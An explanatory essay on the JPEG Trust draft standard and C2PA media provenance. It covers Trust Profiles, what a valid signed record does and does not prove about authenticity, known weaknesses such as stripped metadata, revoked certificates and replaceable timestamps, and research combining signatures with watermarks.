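Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and a newspaper crops it. A newsroom may accept the crop if it recognizes the newspaper's signature. An insurer assessing a flood claim may need the date, the location and the uncropped original, while a court may want a record of everyone who handled the file. Each can put its requirements in a Trust Profile and use the same Trust Indicator Set.

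The drawback is that the newsroom's report on the cropped picture may contain "compliant" and the insurer's "not compliant", and both can be correct under their own rules. A website that showed only the word "compliant" would hide this difference. The full report names the profile and its issuer, but the issuer's name is only text in the file, and the draft does not require anyone to sign a profile. Someone could write a profile that passes every file, using `true()` as the compliance formula, and put a respected organisation's name on it.

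Shared rules would make results easier to compare. Part 2 will supply some of these in what BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 21617-2* describes as a "catalogue of snippets" for building profiles. JPEG still expects communities to adapt profiles to their own needs. A profession that agreed on one profile and published it at a known address would avoid many conflicts between its members, but its results would still be of limited use to outsiders who had not read the rules.

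## Authenticity: what a valid record shows and what it leaves open

### What "authentic" means in the draft

One of the sample Trust Reports in the second-edition draft describes a file as "considered trustworthy according to this profile". The meaning of such wording rests on a few short definitions in the draft, ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025):

- *verifiable*: "able to be checked"
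- *trustworthy*: reliable as being what someone asserts it to be
- *authentic*: verifiable, trustworthy or both
- *modified*: changed
- *manipulated*: changed "with the intention to induce misinterpretation"

Read literally, the standard's definition of "authentic" covers any file that someone can check, even if the check fails. ISO/IEC presumably meant a file that passes. Whether a file is "manipulated" depends on the editor's intention, which no hash or signature can measure. A misleadingly cropped image could be both manipulated and authentic if the editor recorded the crop openly.

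Four cases show how the definitions work:

| Case | Verifiable | Trustworthy | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors stage a street fight and a signing camera photographs it | Yes | Yes as a camera photograph, no as news of a fight | No, because nobody changed the file |
| A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood has a signed caption dating it to this week | Yes | Yes as a flood photograph, no as to its date | Yes if the caption writer meant to mislead, no if it was a mistake |
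| An AI-generated image has a signed AI label | Yes | Yes, as an AI image | No |
| A witness's true photograph has no record | Not through a Trust Record | Only if the reader has other reasons to rely on it | No |

The AI image meets the definition of "authentic" most easily, while the witness's photograph may not meet it at all. Other authors use the word differently. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, reserves "authentic media" for camera or microphone recordings of real scenes, which excludes the AI image. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) ties authenticity to whether the content truthfully represents real events, which would also exclude the staged fight if someone presented it as news.

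### Four separate questions

It is clearer to avoid the word and ask four questions:

| Question | Part of JPEG Trust that answers it |
|---|---|
| Have the bytes changed since signing? | The hard binding and claim signature, for the bytes they cover |
| Who signed? | The certificate, or an identity assertion for a named creator |
| Is that signer trusted for this purpose? | The Trust Profile |
| Did the depicted event happen? | None |

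The standard cannot establish whether a depicted event really happened, because signing begins after the camera has recorded the light. A staged fight and a real one can produce the same pixels, and the signature protects whatever statements the signer adds. Young and colleagues note that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trusting the content depends on trusting the signer. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event occurred.

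A Trust Profile can catch some false claims by comparing the recorded time and place with a news report, but not if the liar has made those details agree. To find out whether a photographed fight was real, an editor needs evidence from outside the file, such as a witness's account or another photographer's pictures.

### Seven threats

An annex to the draft lists seven threats to trust in a media asset, and ISO/IEC describe the list as incomplete. The annex is "informative", meaning that it explains and advises but adds no requirements.

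| Threat | Example | Mitigation in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Removed metadata | A website deletes the Trust Record during an upload | Software should keep metadata it does not recognise; a fingerprint or a separately stored copy can help recover the record |
| Re-encoding | A gallery program recompresses a photograph, so the hash no longer matches | Whoever changes the file updates its record and checks the earlier ones |
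| Replaced provenance | Someone copies metadata from another file | Put the metadata in an assertion |
| Incomplete provenance | A photographer retouches a picture before anyone signs it | If the use requires a full history, everyone involved adds a record at each significant step |
| Disappearing resources | A signer or an online register closes down | The signer remains identifiable, and a Trust Profile decides whether to trust them; the content holder looks after storage |
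| Impostor signers | Someone alters a camera's software before it signs | A Trust Profile names the trusted signers |
| Denied signatures | A photographer denies having signed a picture | A timestamp establishes the date of signing |

The annex calls the last threat "non-reputability", evidently a misspelling of *non-repudiation*, the usual term for preventing such denials.

Most research on these threats concerns C2PA, but much of it applies to JPEG Trust because the two share a record format. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the completed second edition as aligned with C2PA 2.3, two versions later than the one cited in the draft. Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4, partly with formal methods, which use mathematical models to look for flaws in a protocol. They concluded that C2PA did not achieve its security goals, and they report that version 2.3 incorporated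 some of their suggestions but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Their findings on timestamps and unprotected bytes probably carry over to JPEG Trust because they concern the shared format, but their criticism of C2PA's certification programme for products does not automatically apply to ISO/IEC 21617-1.

### When a file loses its record

According to the annex, files shared through applications that strip metadata "should be considered not trustworthy". But metadata is often lost without any intent to deceive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip Content Credentials. A witness could lose a genuine photograph's record by sending it to a newspaper through a messaging app.

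The advice is also hard to apply, because a file that has lost its record can look the same as one that never had one. Elsewhere in the draft, ISO/IEC call the absence of manifests "a valid state". They may have meant only that JPEG Trust cannot establish trust in such a file, in which case "unverified" would be a better word. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this view and treats a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

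The distinction will matter more as signed files become common. Young and colleagues warn that people may start to doubt anything without provenance, including recordings by citizens who documented human rights abuses but had no access to signing tools.

C2PA acknowledges that it does not protect against the complete removal of manifests. Jia and colleagues propose measuring this weakness by *durability*, the probability that a signal can still be recovered after the changes a file typically undergoes on its way to the reader. If services delete the embedded record from 60 of every 100 copies, its durability is 0.4, however strong its signature.

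### Trusting the last signer

In the annex's example chain, signer A validates a picture and signs the first record. B checks A's record before adding another, C checks B's, and D checks C's. A later reader who cannot validate the earlier signers may need to validate only D to conclude that the earlier records were valid at one time.

This conclusion depends on three checks that the reader did not see. D's signature does not prove that D checked C's record, and neither would a written statement from D that the check succeeded. If each signer independently made the check 95% of the time, all three checks would be made for about 86% of files (0.95³). A dishonest signer could also skip the check deliberately. A Trust Profile that relies on the last signer should therefore name organisations known to check what they receive.

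The provenance record can also begin after an image has already been edited. In the annex's example of incomplete provenance, a photographer touches up a picture and sends it to a signer, who signs it as received. Every later check can succeed without revealing the earlier edits. ISO/IEC accept this gap in some settings, such as when a client trusts a wedding photographer's master image. For other uses, a Trust Profile can require certain steps to appear in the record, but it cannot detect unrecorded steps.

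Cryptography could reduce the reliance on honest editors. Perazzo and colleagues propose a croppable signature that stays the same size however large the crop is, so it adds little to a web page. Their prototype offers about 80 bits of security, which is low by current standards. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a picture results only from permitted edits. They allow resizing, compression and blurring as well as cropping, but they are larger and take longer to check. Perazzo and colleagues say that designing a compact signature that survives both cropping and compression remains an open problem. Many websites do both, so their method would not yet cover an ordinary news photograph.

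### Impostors and expired certificates

A Trust Profile can name the signers it accepts, but this check fails if someone gets a trusted device to sign a false record. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a case in which Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one C2PA validator still reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither output showed the revocation.

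C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect readers' privacy. ISO/IEC's validation procedure covers revocation information included in the record, but that information may be missing or older than the revocation. A profile that accepted Nikon cameras by name could therefore still accept the image.

Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to the annex, signers remain identifiable after they disappear, and a profile can specify whether to trust them. This helps only if the validator still displays the signer's name and the reason for the failure. If it shows only "invalid",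 a reader may mistake an old record for a forged one.

### Denied signatures

According to the annex, a timestamp ensures that the signer "cannot dispute the date and time" of signing. But the main text of the draft only recommends timestamps, so a compliant record may not have one.

A timestamp also does not show who used the key. A photographer might accept the date but claim that a thief used the key. That claim is weak if the photographer reported the key stolen in June and the timestamp is from May.

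This reasoning fails if someone can change the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a C2PA timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest time service certifies only the current time, so a replacement from one would be dated later than the original. In this example, a replacement from July would make the photographer's signature from May look like the thief's work. The draft requires C2PA's timestamp format, so the same problem probably affects JPEG Trust. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using signed assertions that contain timestamps as better evidence of when someone created or signed the content.

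### Redaction and encryption

A complete record can endanger the people in it. For example, a photograph's location may reveal where a source lives. ISO/IEC offer two ways to withhold such information.

*Redaction* removes an assertion from an earlier Trust Manifest. The claim in a later manifest has to list the removal, so that a reader can distinguish it from tampering. The reader can still see that an assertion is missing, and the assertion's address may reveal its type. The later claim's signature identifies who signed for the removal. The reader cannot recover the content from the redacted record, but the original claim still contains the assertion's hash, so someone who kept a copy could prove that it matches.

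*Encryption* keeps the assertion in the record but makes it unreadable without a key. The program puts the encrypted data into a special JUMBF box and includes the box's hash in the claim, so a reader without the key can still check that nobody has changed the encrypted data since signing. The program can keep the original label, which reveals the type of information, or use the neutral label "jpt.protected_assertion". The signer can use different keys for different assertions, for example to let an editor read the location but not the photographer's name. The signer can also attach access rules, which the claim protects against changes.

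The draft forbids encrypting bindings and actions. Encrypting a binding would prevent the public from checking whether the record belongs to the file, and encrypting the actions would let an editor hide a deceptive edit. But the ban also leaves details in the actions visible, such as the time of an edit or a written reason for it, so a newspaper that blurs a child's face should not name the child in the reason.

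Software can also encrypt part of the picture itself, such as a face, and replace it with placeholder content. This changes the file, so the draft requires a new manifest that links to the unprotected version's latest manifest.

Encryption may be safer than leaving private data outside the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a Google Pixel 10 Pro put GPS data in the part of the file that the hash excludes. C2PA allows such exclusions so that users can remove private details later. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. Putting the location in an encrypted assertion would keep it private and protect it against changes.

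### Records that contradict a watermark

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a signed record omits the use of AI. The researchers generated 500 images and gave each an invisible watermark identifying it as AI-generated. They then signed one set of copies with an accurate AI label and another with a record that mentioned only an edit in a photo program.

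All 500 misleading records passed the cryptographic checks. The signatures worked as intended, but the statements they protected were incomplete. C2PA-based software on a public verification site displayed one example as human-edited, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was about the issuer of the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves.

Nemecek and colleagues then checked the record and the watermark together. The watermark had 256 bits, and the detector required at least 75% of them, or 192, to match. With random, independent bits, the average would be 128 matches, and 192 is eight standard deviations above that, so chance matches should be extremely rare. The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including copies that the researchers had compressed, cropped or processed to imitate a screenshot. Even in the worst case, about 90% of the bits survived.

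The perfect score comes from a limited test in which the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, used one watermarking method, and included no genuine camera photographs. A weaker watermark might not survive editing, and an attacker could add a false watermark to a real photograph. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which signal is wrong.

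In JPEG Trust, a Trust Profile can compare the recorded source type with a watermark detector's result, since a Trust Indicator Set can include both. The profile could also require a Trust Declaration, which must state how the asset originated. Someone who wanted to hide the use of AI would then have to sign a false statement instead of leaving one out.

### Microsoft's assessment

Young and colleagues analyzed the possible outcomes of combining signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, but did not run an experiment. They assumed that a secure online service had created and signed a file and stored its record, watermark number and fingerprint. They then listed 60 combinations of results that could occur after attacks or errors. Microsoft co-founded C2PA.

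Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, by one of two routes:

- The file has a valid C2PA manifest, and its hash matches.
- The file has a watermark that leads to a stored C2PA manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Both routes require an exact match, so a watermark can help with a file that has lost its record, but not if a website has also compressed the picture. Some combinations are much more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no confirmed provenance until C2PA is more widespread. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals, such as fingerprint matches, to forensic specialists.

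"High confidence" means that the file and the statements are as the signer left them, though the statements may still be false. According to Young and colleagues, a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results because its owner may be able to alter the signing software or misuse the key. They recommend secure hardware inside the device, which some phones already have. This problem affects JPEG Trust because a camera may write the Trust Declaration, on which the rest of the record depends. C2PA 2.3 introduced certificates that indicate how secure the signing environment is, and a Trust Profile could use this information if the published second edition supports it.

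Even an accurate record can mislead. An attacker could make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that a website labels it "AI-generated", and then use the label to dismiss a real event. Young and colleagues call this a *reversal attack* and recommend showing the edited area and, where possible, the original image. JPEG Trust's region of interest can identify the edited area, but only if the editing program records it and the website displays it.

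### Evidence or verdict

Defenders of signed provenance can reply that it was never meant to prove that a picture is true. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content", which leaves the reader to judge whether the picture represents the event truthfully. Golaszewski and colleagues accept provenance as a useful partial step towards assessing authenticity but criticise some promotional material for overstating what C2PA can do.

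The reply is convincing for the staged fight and the false flood caption, where the record accurately preserves what the signer stated. It is less convincing for ignored revocations, replaced timestamps and altered locations, because these make the history itself unreliable. Golaszewski and colleagues therefore advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now.

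Jia and colleagues argue that the strength of the evidence should match the consequences of a mistake. In their example, a detector's score justifies a closer look at a picture but not a public accusation. They also want decisions to be open to change when better evidence appears. With JPEG Trust, this means evaluating the file again instead of relying on an old Trust Report. An October 2025 report that accepted the Nikon camera's signature could still be in the file, correctly signed, after Nikon revoked the certificate in November.
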